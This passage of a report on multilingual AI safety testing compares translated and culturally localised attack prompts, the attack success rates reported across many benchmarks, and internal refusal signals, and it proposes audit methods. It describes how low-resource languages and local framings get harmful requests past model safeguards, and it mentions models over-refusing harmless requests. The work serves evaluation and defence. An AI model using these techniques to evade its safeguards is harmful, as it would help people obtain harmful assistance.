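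Country-specific additions like these were a separate category. In regional languages, annotators confirmed bias in 77.3% of the answers that participants had flagged in this category, the highest share of the five categories. In English, the share was 44.3%, the lowest. These figures leave out the answers nobody flagged, so they are not failure rates. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the next round had over 80 participants from 14 countries but tested for data leakage, so it did little to extend the list of biases.

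Gaikwad names three findings that would count against the argument:

1. An automated attacker confined to an English-centred list finds local harms elsewhere as often as people from those places do.
2. The harms that escape English tests are spread randomly across languages and legal systems.
3. Incident reporting has no bias by language or access, and developers absorb reports of non-English harms as quickly as English ones.

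The first condition is hard to meet if "confined" means that the attacker can never leave the list. Every harm not on the list then has a probability of zero, which makes the argument true by definition. In practice, developers often give a language model the list as a starting point, and the model can write about harms that are not on it. A fair test would let the model propose new categories, then compare them with those that local people proposed in the same amount of time. The overlap figures for SPICE and SAFARI support Gaikwad's position, but neither study ran this test with a current model.

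For the second condition, Gaikwad's test in six languages is limited because it used translations of the same English prompts, so it couldn't show which local harms the English list lacked. The additions in Singapore and the four universities' clusters are better evidence that the omissions follow a pattern.

### Why incident reports don't fill the gap

Developers can fix harms they didn't foresee in the next version of a model, once people report them. Gaikwad accepts that this has probably helped, since models now resist harmful requests in less common languages much better than they did in 2023. But someone has to report the harm, in a language the recipients read, to an institution that passes it on, so faster fixes don't help people whose reports never reach the developer.

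Public incident databases are skewed. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language media and includes only a very small fraction of the incidents the media report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, using this database and two others, all of which rely mainly on English-language sources. It adds that reporting favours sudden, visible events over harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the databases also overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries.

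*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and make it public, and biases at each stage multiply. If each of four filters let through half the incidents that reached it, about 6% would enter the database. If each let through only a fifth, as might happen in a language that few journalists read, 0.16% would. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to challenge it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the problem.

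This is good evidence for the part of Gaikwad's third condition about bias in reporting. It is weaker evidence about how quickly developers act, because developers also receive complaints directly from users, and public databases are little help in judging how biased those complaints are. An auditor can still use incident databases to add items to a local list, but the absence of a country's harms from these databases is not evidence that the country has none.

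### Generators that search the web

A generator with a search tool is a harder case for Gaikwad, because it isn't limited to what it learned in training. It could easily find jeonse fraud, since Korean newspapers and the land ministry publish figures on it, but it could not find a spoken slur that nobody has written about. For harms between these extremes, much depends on whether the generator searches in the local language and identifies the harms described in the results.

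An auditor can use the local list to estimate how much web search could improve coverage. In the earlier example, the dataset missed 140 of the 200 harms on the list. Suppose the people who reported those 140 can find web pages about 90 of them. A perfect search would raise coverage from 60 harms to 150, or 75%, and people would still have to supply the other 50. The auditor should keep the list offline during this test, because a generator that searched the web could find a public list and copy it. SPICE and SAFARI are both public, so such a generator could cover all of either one this way.

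## Comparing translated and localised test prompts

A list of local harms can show what a safety dataset leaves out, but test prompts are needed to see how a model responds when someone asks about those harms. Most multilingual safety tests use prompts translated from English, with the content of each request unchanged. A localised prompt is rewritten to fit the institutions, groups or customs of one place. The two kinds often give different results, and recent studies disagree about which draws more unsafe answers.

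### What each kind can reveal

Suppose an English test includes a request for help with a rental scam in which the victim loses a month's rent. In the Korean translation, the victim still loses a month's rent. If a model refuses the English request but helps with the Korean one, either the refusal has not carried over to Korean or the translation has changed the request. Translated prompts therefore measure whether refusals transfer between languages. They cost little to produce, and because the content stays the same, a tester can compare twenty languages on one set of requests.

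The localised version of the same request would be about a jeonse deposit. If the model refuses the translated scam but helps with the jeonse one, its refusals carry over to the Korean language but don't cover a form the fraud takes in Korea. A tester who used only the translation would report that the model was safe.

Localised prompts make countries harder to compare, since a higher rate in Thailand than in Japan may only mean that the Thai prompts describe different harms. They are also usually adapted from English requests, so they miss harms that have no English counterpart. For those harms, people have to write prompts from scratch or collect real text. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 45,000 items in 12 languages, combines translated, localised and native material for this reason. It cites earlier research in which models produced significantly less toxic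 output when given translated text than when given text written by native speakers.

### Building a matched pair

To find out what localising adds, a tester needs two prompts that differ only in their local content:

1. Choose an English request whose type of harm is clear.
2. Translate it, and have a fluent speaker correct the translation.
3. Write the localised version. Change the institution, group or place, but keep the action, the amount of detail requested and how openly the user states a bad purpose.
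4. Ask people who know the place whether both versions sound natural and whether an unsafe answer would do about as much harm in each case.
5. Write a harmless twin of each version, to check for over-refusal.
6. Give all the versions to the same model under the same settings, and have the same judge score the answers without being told which version each came from.

The second step matters because a model that misreads a garbled prompt will look safer than it is. Ning and colleagues checked 500 items in Bengali and 500 in Malay, and found errors in 71% of a language model's plain Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Estimating and refining the translations cut these figures to 12% and 3%.

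Each pair then has one of four outcomes, which the tester counts:

| | Localised version: safe answer | Localised version: unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Translated version: safe answer** | a | b |
| **Translated version: unsafe answer** | c | d |

With n pairs, the attack success rate is (c + d)/n for the translated prompts and (b + d)/n for the localised ones. The difference between them is:

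(b − c)/n

The difference between the two rates doesn't show how large b is. If 60 of 500 requests fail only when localised and another 60 fail only when translated, the rates are identical, yet a translated test misses 60 failures. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester divides b − c by √(b + c). A result above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual if localising made no difference. With b = 80 and c = 40 in a test of 500 requests, the localised rate is 8 percentage points higher and the result is about 3.7.

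### Translated tests since 2023

In late 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got harmful requests past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by using languages with few digital resources. The figure is still widely known, but the model is now three years old.

Gaikwad compares it with a small test from 2026, in which Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with downloadable weights, answered requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. A translation model translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a small guard model labelled the answers. The guard model labelled none of the 75 English answers unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers in the other five languages (9.3%). The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

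Requests that came with background text accounted for most of the failures. They drew unsafe answers 24 times out of 125 in the five languages, compared with 11 out of 250 for requests that stood alone. Gaikwad left out requests for copyrighted text because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones.

The test is good evidence that this model was less safe in the five languages taken together, but the figures for single languages are rough. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers that the guard model labelled unsafe. Even in English, where the observed rate of unsafe answers was zero, the Wilson interval extends to about 5%.

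The fall from 79% to 9.3% is also a poor measure of progress, because the model, requests and judges all differ, and the method of counting may too. Gaikwad's 9.3% is an average over languages, but someone who wants a harmful answer can try several languages and needs only one to work. Between 13% and 47% of Gaikwad's 75 requests worked in at least one language, depending on how often the same request worked in several.

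*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested newer open models on a much larger scale. Its MSafeTemp collection, which AI models generated from English templates, includes one track based on 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages and another based on 500 WildGuardMix requests in 44 languages. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to no more than 0.5% of the translated prompts on either track. GPT-OSS-20B also refused between 32% and 45% of the prompts' harmless counterparts. Those figures probably overstate how often it refuses harmless requests, because human raters agreed that a "harmless" prompt was harmless only 65% of the time.

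Other models' results changed a lot with language, and not always for the worse. On the HarmBench track, Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of the English originals unsafely but did so for 13.7% of the translated prompts. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. A model's English result therefore does not reliably predict its results in other languages, or even whether they will be better or worse.

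LinguaSafe found similarly mixed results in models from 2024 and early 2025. Its vulnerability score combines a multiple-choice test of recognising harm with the rate of unsafe answers, and lower scores are better. Only four of the nine models scored best in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.95 in English, 5.93 in Thai and 28.27 in Hungarian. It also often refused harmless requests in Thai, so its good score there may partly reflect general caution. Because each language in LinguaSafe has a different mix of translated, localised and native text, these scores cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the content.

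### Results from developers and governments

The companies with the most widely used models publish less detail by language. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), 94.67% of answers were harmless, compared with 99.53% when the model had the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service. The model refused none of the harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% with it.

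These rates pool all seven languages, so they can hide a poor result in one of them. If the test used equal numbers of prompts per language and six languages had a failure rate of 3%, the seventh could have a failure rate of about 19% and the overall result would still be 94.67%. The seven languages do not include Hausa, Swahili, Thai or Khmer. The model is also no longer Anthropic's latest. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

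Government institutes have jointly tested AI models across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes one such test by bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks, and compared model judges with human ones. Local institutes can catch translation errors that a single developer would miss. But because the prompts were translations, the test measured how well safeguards carry over between languages and did not cover local harms.

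The joint tests also seem to have stopped, at least in public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three published exercises by the international network of institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none after that. The multilingual exercise was the one in February 2025, so its results predate every leading model of late 2026.

### Higher rates in four Asian languages

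*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that localising reveals more unsafe behaviour. Choi, Lim and Kim built 500 matched pairs of prompts in each of Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, covering 12 categories of harm. They took the English requests from at least six existing datasets and kept only those that six leading models all placed in the same category.

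For the translated half, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated each request directly. For the adapted half, a model reduced each request to a template with blanks for details such as the target, place and method. Experts on each country's language and culture had collected news reports, legal information and cases from online communities, which Gemini used to fill the blanks. The experts then checked that the results read naturally and kept the original intent.

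The researchers tested both halves on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and Gemma-3-12B. Adapted prompts had the higher attack success rate in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1 judged the answers and also scored how plausible each prompt was and how deeply it reflected the local culture.

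| Language | Attack success, translated | Attack success, adapted | Plausibility out of 5, translated and adapted | Cultural depth out of 3, translated and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | 4.22 and 4.80 | 0.04 and 1.74 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | 2.84 and 4.37 | 0.42 and 1.89 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | 3.08 and 4.26 | 0.07 and 1.40 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 4.49 and 4.88 | 0.15 and 2.51 |

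The rise ranged from 2.6 points for EXAONE to 18.6 for Gemma, both in Khmer. Gemma had the lowest rate on translated prompts in every language but also the largest average rise, nearly 15 points. A developer who chose it based on translated prompts alone would have missed that rise.

The kinds of harm behind the rise also differed by country. In Korean, the rate for illegal activities rose by 21.3 points, which Choi, Lim and Kim connect with local digital crimes, including rental fraud. In Khmer, the rate for illegal activities fell by 9.2 points, while the rate for bias and hate rose by 24.4. The rate for privacy violations rose by between 10.3 and 14.5 points in all four languages, perhaps because people in the four countries use similar messaging services and social media. Rates rose in 44 of the 48 combinations of category and language. The largest exception was false or misleading information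 in Korean, where the rate fell by 15.5 points. Each language had only about 42 prompts per category, so changes of a few points in a single category mean little.

It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from local content, because the translated prompts were also less plausible and fitted their harm categories less well. In one extreme case, Japanese prompts for toxic language, the translated prompts scored 0.56 out of 5 for fit, compared with 4.25 for the adapted ones. Many of the translations may therefore hardly have been requests for toxic language, and some of the 14.1-point rise in that category could come from the adapted prompts being proper requests for it.

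Poor translations probably don't explain the whole rise in attack success, however. Korean and Khmer translations were already highly plausible, yet their rates rose by 9.1 and 8.5 points. Japanese gained the most plausibility but had the smallest rise. Gains in cultural depth don't predict the rise either, since Khmer gained the most depth but had the second-smallest rise. Both patterns are inconclusive because they come from only four languages.

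The absolute rates also need to be read with caution. On translated prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 37.6% to 59.8% of the time in this study, but only 6.7% to 10.7% of the time in Gaikwad's test of the same model, which used different requests, languages and judges. The comparison between the two halves of this study is more reliable because the same judge scored both, though a judge that misreads local material could still bias it.

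### Lower rates in MSafeTemp

Neuwinger and colleagues also made localised prompts, and for most models these drew fewer unsafe answers than the translated ones. In comparisons matched across languages, localising lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models on the HarmBench track and six of seven on the WildGuardMix track. On HarmBench, the average attack success rate fell from 5.3% on translated prompts to 2.6% on localised ones for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 13.0% to 6.0% for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, but rose from 10.1% to 12.2% for the smaller Apertus-8B. Many requests had no suitable local entity, so the translated and localised averages cover different sets of requests, and the matched comparisons are better evidence.

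Neuwinger and colleagues then kept the wording fixed except for a blank, which they filled with either a generic detail or a local one. The models failed about equally often on the two versions, but often on different requests. Only 40% to 45% of the requests that failed in at least one version failed in both. Of the requests that failed in just one version, about 45% failed with the local detail.

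Of every 100 requests that fail in at least one version, 40 to 45 fail in both, 30 to 33 fail only with the generic detail, and 25 to 27 fail only with the local detail. A tester who used only translated prompts would miss about a quarter of the failures, even though the overall failure rate was no lower than with localised prompts.

But some of that quarter may have little to do with local culture. Models are sensitive to small changes of any kind. In the same evaluation, testing each template with only one set of details missed roughly half of those that could draw an unsafe answer. Replacing one generic detail with another would therefore also produce failures that occur in only one version. A tester can measure this effect by adding a second translated version, with a different generic detail, to every pair. If the localised version produces no more new failures than the second translation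 does, the extra failures come from changing the details, whether or not the new ones are local.

### How both results can hold

The two studies tested different models. The Asian study used four small models, whose rates on translated prompts ranged from 12.8% to 68.2%. MSafeTemp included newer and larger models, some with rates below 1%, which leaves very little room for a local detail to affect the results. Apertus-8B, which did worse on localised HarmBench prompts, is about the size of the models in the Asian study. But size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the results for a later Apertus model, also with 8 billion parameters, hardly changed.

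They also changed different amounts of the prompt. Choi, Lim and Kim could fill several blanks with material from real cases, so one request might combine a local crime with its setting and usual victims. MSafeTemp replaced one detail with a local entity and kept the rest of the English scenario. Adding a Korean bank's name to an American rental scam doesn't turn it into jeonse fraud, and the model can still recognise the scam it learned to refuse.

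The source of the local material may also matter. Experts collected it for the Asian study, while MSafeTemp used model-generated lists of local groups, events and institutions, which probably favour well-known names. Naming a notorious extremist group may make a request easier to recognise as harmful than using a generic phrase would. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that a local entity can make a prompt more severe than its English original, which could lead a well-trained model to refuse more often. The lists would also lack any coded slur that the generating model had never learned. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it.

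Finally, the headline figures measure different things. Attack success rates show how often a model fails, which depends on b − c in the table of outcomes, while Neuwinger and colleagues' figure of about 45% concerns which requests fail and depends on b itself. Localised prompts can therefore lower the average attack success rate and still uncover failures that nobody would find otherwise.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same models four versions of each request: a translation, a second translation with a different generic detail, a version with one local entity, and a version with a fully local scenario. Local experts would supply the material for half of the localised prompts, and a model would supply it for the other half. If only the fully local scenarios raised the rate, single substitutions would be too weak a test of local harm. If only the expert material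 raised it, the generator's gaps would be affecting the test as well as the training data.

For an auditor with a limited budget, the evidence favours using both translated and localised prompts. Translated prompts are a cheap way to find languages in which a model often fails to refuse harmful requests of every kind. Localised prompts are worth their higher cost even where the failure rate on translated prompts is low, but the auditor should report the additional failures they reveal as well as the change in the average rate.

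### Signals inside the model

Researchers have also examined the models' internal workings to find out why transfer is weak. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) built literal and localised prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, rewrote them for their own communities, and checked one another's work.

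Earlier research had found that refusal is linked to a particular direction in a model's internal numbers. When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. The result, u, is the English refusal direction. They did the same in each African language to get v, and calculated how much of the English signal remained:

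retained signal = (v · u)/(u · u) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If harmful and safe Hausa prompts differed exactly as the English ones do, the retained signal would be 100%. A difference in an unrelated direction gives 0%, and one in the opposite direction gives a negative figure.

The paper gives detailed results for 12 combinations of language and model. In 11 of them, the retained signal was below 10% and often negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. The models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

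Localising made little difference here. The retained signal was lower for localised prompts than for literal ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than about 3 percentage points. The two kinds of prompt also produced very similar directions within each language. In these models, translation alone removed most of the English signal. That may help explain why localising has no uniform effect, since a signal that is already close to zero can't fall much further.

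Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin a reply with a standard refusal phrase, in English or in the language of the prompt. The average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. Both figures are very low, but the measure counts only set phrases, so it would miss a refusal worded differently or one given in French when the model should have answered in Twi.

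Oppong and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational. They observed that the English signal was weak in these languages, but did not change the signal to see whether the models' behaviour changed with it. They suspect that the models understand the harmful request but fail to connect it with refusal. One fluent, relevant and unsafe Mistral answer in Swahili fits this account. In many other cases the models repeated the prompt, changed language or wrote nonsense, which suggests that they understood little. The models also break Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the measurements before safety training has any effect.

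Oppong and colleagues propose finding the cause with activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another and observes what changes. If a model began to refuse harmful Hausa prompts after receiving the numbers from the matching English prompts, and still answered harmless Hausa prompts, the missing signal would be a cause of the failure. If it still answered the harmful prompts or produced nonsense, the problem would more likely lie in how the model reads Hausa.

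## Telling refusal, incomprehension and unawareness apart

An attack success rate counts unsafe answers but doesn't show why the other answers were safe, whether the test prompts are translated or localised. Suppose a landlord asks three models for help in misusing tenants' jeonse deposits, and a judge marks all three answers safe. The first model recognised the fraud and refused (refusal). The second misread the Korean and wrote about something else (incomprehension). The third understood the request but saw nothing wrong with it (unawareness), and gave general advice on deposits that doesn't fit jeonse. The second model may become dangerous when its Korean improves, and the third may become dangerous as soon as the landlord explains how the contract works.

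### Three measures instead of one

Choi and colleagues designed *XL-SafetyBench* to separate outcomes like these. It has 5,500 cases covering ten countries in one language each: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (Hindi), Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (Arabic). Each country has 450 attack prompts and 100 everyday scenarios.

The attack prompts cover 50 kinds of harm per country, half shared by all ten countries and half specific to that country. For each kind, the researchers kept three openly harmful requests and disguised each in three ways. The scenarios cover 20 local sensitivities per country, meaning norms, taboos or laws that a user could break without realising. One Turkish example is that throwing bread away is disrespectful. In each scenario, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions the problem in passing.

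A model with web search proposed the country-specific harms and the sensitivities, and other models wrote the prompts. Two native speakers per country then independently rejected or ranked the candidates. They could not add their own items, so the benchmark probably favours harms that models can find and describe.

Besides the attack success rate, the researchers report two other measures:

- The neutral-safe rate is the share of attack prompts that draw an irrelevant or incoherent answer.
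- The cultural sensitivity rate is the share of relevant answers to the scenarios that explicitly recognise the embedded problem.

Choi and colleagues call answers to attack prompts "ideal safe" if they are neither unsafe nor neutral-safe, meaning that they are both relevant and safe. The term slightly overstates what these answers show. Every attack prompt contains a disguise, so a model may refuse because the disguise looks suspicious, without understanding the local harm behind it. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and agreed with native speakers on 82.9% of sampled attack answers and 87.6% of sampled scenario answers.

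### When a safe answer is a misunderstanding

The researchers tested ten leading models and 27 local ones, three from each country except the United States. The leading models hardly ever gave irrelevant or incoherent answers to the attack prompts, but several local models often did.

| Local model | Unsafe | Irrelevant or incoherent | Relevant and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
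| Kumru-2B (Türkiye) | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
| EXAONE-236B (South Korea) | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

On the same Hindi prompts, Sarvam-105B gave a relevant, safe answer 63.7% of the time and Param2-17B almost never did, yet Param2-17B looks safer if judged by attack success rate alone. CroissantLLM's figures are less certain because the researchers had to leave out 100 of its 450 prompts, nearly all because they were too long for the model.

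Across the 27 local models, the attack success rate and the neutral-safe rate correlated at −0.81. Some negative correlation is expected because an answer can't be both unsafe and neutral-safe. If the three shares in the table varied equally from model to model, any two of them would correlate at −0.5. The actual correlation is stronger, but the individual models are better evidence. Of the seven with attack success rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than relevant, safe ones.

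The problem is worse in languages with few digital resources. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) translated 400 harmful English prompts, over half of them newly written for Nigeria, into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers then scored harm and comprehension separately. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba prompts, but showed that it understood only 8%. In Pidgin, which shares much more vocabulary with English, it understood 87% and answered 28% harmfully. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and answered only 6% harmfully, so good comprehension doesn't have to make a model less safe.

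Comprehension is hard to judge from a model's answers alone. GPT-4o mini scored 72% for comprehension in Yoruba and 50% in English, probably because it refused 47% of the English prompts, and a brief refusal gives little sign of whether the model understood. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested comprehension separately by asking models to summarise the user's goal in English. Four small open models did this correctly for 99.2% of harmful requests in English, but for 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

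In their main experiment, the models could open an English web page that directly assisted with the harm, and the researchers scored their answers. Leaving aside requests for copyrighted text, translation made little difference when the small models could summarise the request, with 67.9% of answers harmful in English and 71.0% in the four languages. When they couldn't summarise it, the share fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the four languages. Incomprehension gave some protection, but over half the answers were still harmful, presumably because the page already contained the harmful material and the model only had to pass it on.

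*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test in seven African languages, labels an answer "deflected" if it neither helps nor refuses. On average across 16 models, switching from English to African languages raised the attack success rate only from 15.8% to 17.2%, but refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Some deflections may be deliberate, since Gemini-3.1-Pro also deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, which it surely understood.

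A comparison of two Grok models suggests that refusals and unsafe answers can both rise as comprehension improves. On Amharic prompts written for African settings, Grok-3 deflected 50.2% and the later Grok-4.3 deflected 27.4%. Refusals rose from 36.7% to 54.2%, and unsafe answers from 13.1% to 18.4%. Incomprehension doesn't explain every failure in these languages. *TukaBench* doesn't examine the models' internal workings, but *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones internally in languages where they refuse much less often.

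### Knowing a custom and noticing it

The leading models gave relevant answers to nearly all the scenarios in *XL-SafetyBench*, so their failures there have another cause. The drop in recognition described earlier, from 83.2% in short messages to 49.9% in longer tasks, allows a rough split between ignorance and inattention. The models missed 16.8% of the problems in short messages and 50.1% in longer tasks. Even if they missed all of that 16.8% again in the longer tasks, at least 66% of their failures there involved problems they had recognised in the short version.

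GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 scored about the same on the short messages (84.9% and 83.9%), but on the longer tasks they scored 64.4% and 25.4%. A direct test of knowledge would not have shown this difference. Choi and colleagues point out that the two kinds of prompt also differ in length and framing, so the drop may have several causes.

Ignorance probably matters more outside this benchmark, because a model proposed the sensitivities in it. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared estimates from GPT-5 and three other leading models with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. For many scenarios, they were also poor at identifying which societies disapproved more.

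Tests of computer-use agents, which are models that operate programs and websites for a user, show a similar gap outside culture between knowing about a danger and noticing it. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) created 600 tasks in which no single page reveals the danger. In one, the agent must book a spa session for a pregnant woman. One page records advice that she avoid water above 38 °C, and another lists the hot tub at 40 °C.

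General-purpose open models and several flagship models carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the hazard in one sentence, the rates fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The same models finished 91.8% to 99.6% of matched harmless tasks, so they could do the work and were not refusing everything. Proprietary Claude and GPT models caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, though three of the five versions tested left much of the harmless work undone.

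Naming the hazard reduced these failures much more than telling the agent to check the screen for anything unsafe. For one DeepSeek model without its reasoning mode, the general warning cut harmful runs from 77.6% to 55.5%, while a sentence from the user naming the hazard cut them to 7.4%. The specific warning worked much less well when it appeared in an email on the screen instead of in the user's instruction. All the tasks were in English and none concerned local customs, so the effects may be larger or smaller for local harms.

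Stating the relevant fact also helped in a test of how models answer children. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, gave 13 models questions a child might ask. Wording that implied a child was asking raised the average safety score by 0.887 points on a five-point scale, and an instruction stating the child's age range raised it by 1.667.

### Resistance to attacks and awareness of customs

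A model with a low attack success rate can still miss local problems. Grok-4.20 answered 30.6% of the attack prompts unsafely, compared with 43.4% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, but it recognised only 25.4% of the embedded problems. Gemini-3.1-Pro recognised 76.1%, the highest cultural sensitivity rate of the ten leading models. Claude-4.5-Sonnet did well on both measures, with an attack success rate of 2.8% and a cultural sensitivity rate of 68.2%.

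The correlation between the two measures is weak across the seven closed models (−0.27), but they could still be moderately linked. With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about ±0.75 would have been statistically significant. The contrast between Gemini and Grok is a better reason than this correlation to report both scores.

The ten models did best on the United States, with an average attack success rate of 34.5% and a cultural sensitivity rate of 69.5%. Attacks worked most often for the United Arab Emirates (57.0%) and South Korea (52.8%), while the models recognised the smallest share of embedded problems for India (37.7%) and Türkiye (38.5%). South Korea also had the second-highest cultural sensitivity rate, 59.8%, so models that recognise a country's customs fairly well may still be vulnerable to attacks about it. The models recognised 56.3% of legal problems but only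 31.5% of those involving symbols and gifts, such as the chrysanthemums.

Models built for a particular country were no better at recognising problems involving its customs. The best of these 27 models, EXAONE-236B, recognised 30.0% of the problems in the Korean scenarios, compared with 89.0% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

The benchmark tests each country in only one language, so it can't separate the effect of the country from that of the language. Choi and colleagues also translated the scenarios for seven countries into English. This raised the cultural sensitivity rate by 1.3 to 4.2 points for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, and lowered it by 0.9 to 6.3 points for Spain, France and Germany. One possible explanation is that much of the models' training text about non-European customs is in English. The differences are small, and the researchers treat the pattern as only suggestive.

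The benchmark doesn't systematically cover regional dialects, so its Arabic results for the Emirates may not apply well to users in Morocco. The benchmark also includes only attack prompts that had already worked on one of three older OpenAI or Google models. Newer models from those companies may look worse than the others partly for this reason.

### Refusals that hide knowledge

Refusals can also make a model look more ignorant than it is. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, gave 26 models survey questions that people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa had answered. When a model refused, they examined the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. On 29 sensitive questions, about subjects such as religious tolerance and gender equality, these probabilities scored 0.718 for closeness to the local survey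 results, where 1 is a perfect match. The answers models gave freely scored 0.690.

The difference is small, and the refused and answered questions it compares may not be equally difficult. It also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. The study is still a good reason not to treat a refusal as proof of ignorance. Zahraei and colleagues classify 11 of the 29 questions as cases where models often refused but had fairly accurate information, and nine as cases where models answered readily but inaccurately. They expect training data from the region to help with the nine, whereas the other 11 depend on what safety training teaches models to decline. They take no position on whether a model should express a view that most people in a country hold.

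### Testing each harm three ways

An auditor can tell these failures apart by testing each local harm in three separate conversations:

1. Ask about the harm directly. For example, is there any reason not to take chrysanthemums to a host in France?
2. Put the same problem inside a larger task. The user wants a packing list, train times and a thank-you note, and mentions that they will bring chrysanthemums.
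3. Repeat the larger task with the local fact added, in this case that the French put chrysanthemums on graves.

The model passes the second and third tests if it mentions the problem and still helps with the trip. For a malicious request, it passes if it declines the harmful part and gives a relevant reason. People who know the place should judge the answers. Harmless versions of each task, such as one where a visitor brings tulips, would show whether the model warns about everything.

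For jeonse, the direct question could be how a building's debts affect a tenant's deposit. In the larger task, a landlord asks the model to polish an advertisement that leaves out large debts mentioned in the landlord's notes. The added fact is that lenders may have first claim on the money if the home is sold, so the tenant could lose the deposit. Facts about how to carry out a fraud, rather than about who could get hurt, belong in the open-book test described earlier.

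One task per harm is too few, because models are inconsistent. *XL-SafetyBench* uses five. A model that detects a problem half the time would miss it in all five tasks only about 3% of the time, if its misses are independent.

| Direct question | Larger task | Task with the fact | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The model notices the harm unprompted | None, but retest later versions |
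| Pass | Fail | Pass | It knows the fact but doesn't use it | Examples with the problem as a side detail |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | It lacks the fact | Local people supply the fact |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | It has the fact but doesn't act on it | Training on how to respond |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Incomprehension, or several gaps at once | Check comprehension first |
| Any other pattern | | | A refusal, chance or a badly worded test | Reword and repeat |

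If a model answers the direct question correctly but fails the larger task, more definitions probably won't help much, because it already has the information. A standing instruction to consider local customs is easy to try, but the *SEAM* results suggest it would fix only some of the failures.

Before concluding that the model lacks a fact, the auditor should ask about it directly in both English and the local language, and check whether the model answered wrongly or refused. If the fact is missing, people who know the place can add it to the training data or to a source that the model searches. In an example from *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a model added culturally relevant clothing advice to an answer about sunscreen once the prompt included the norm. *NORMCRAFT* also cautions that supplying cultural knowledge doesn't settle which norms apply to a situation. A model given a list of 500 customs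 could therefore still fail to notice the relevant one.

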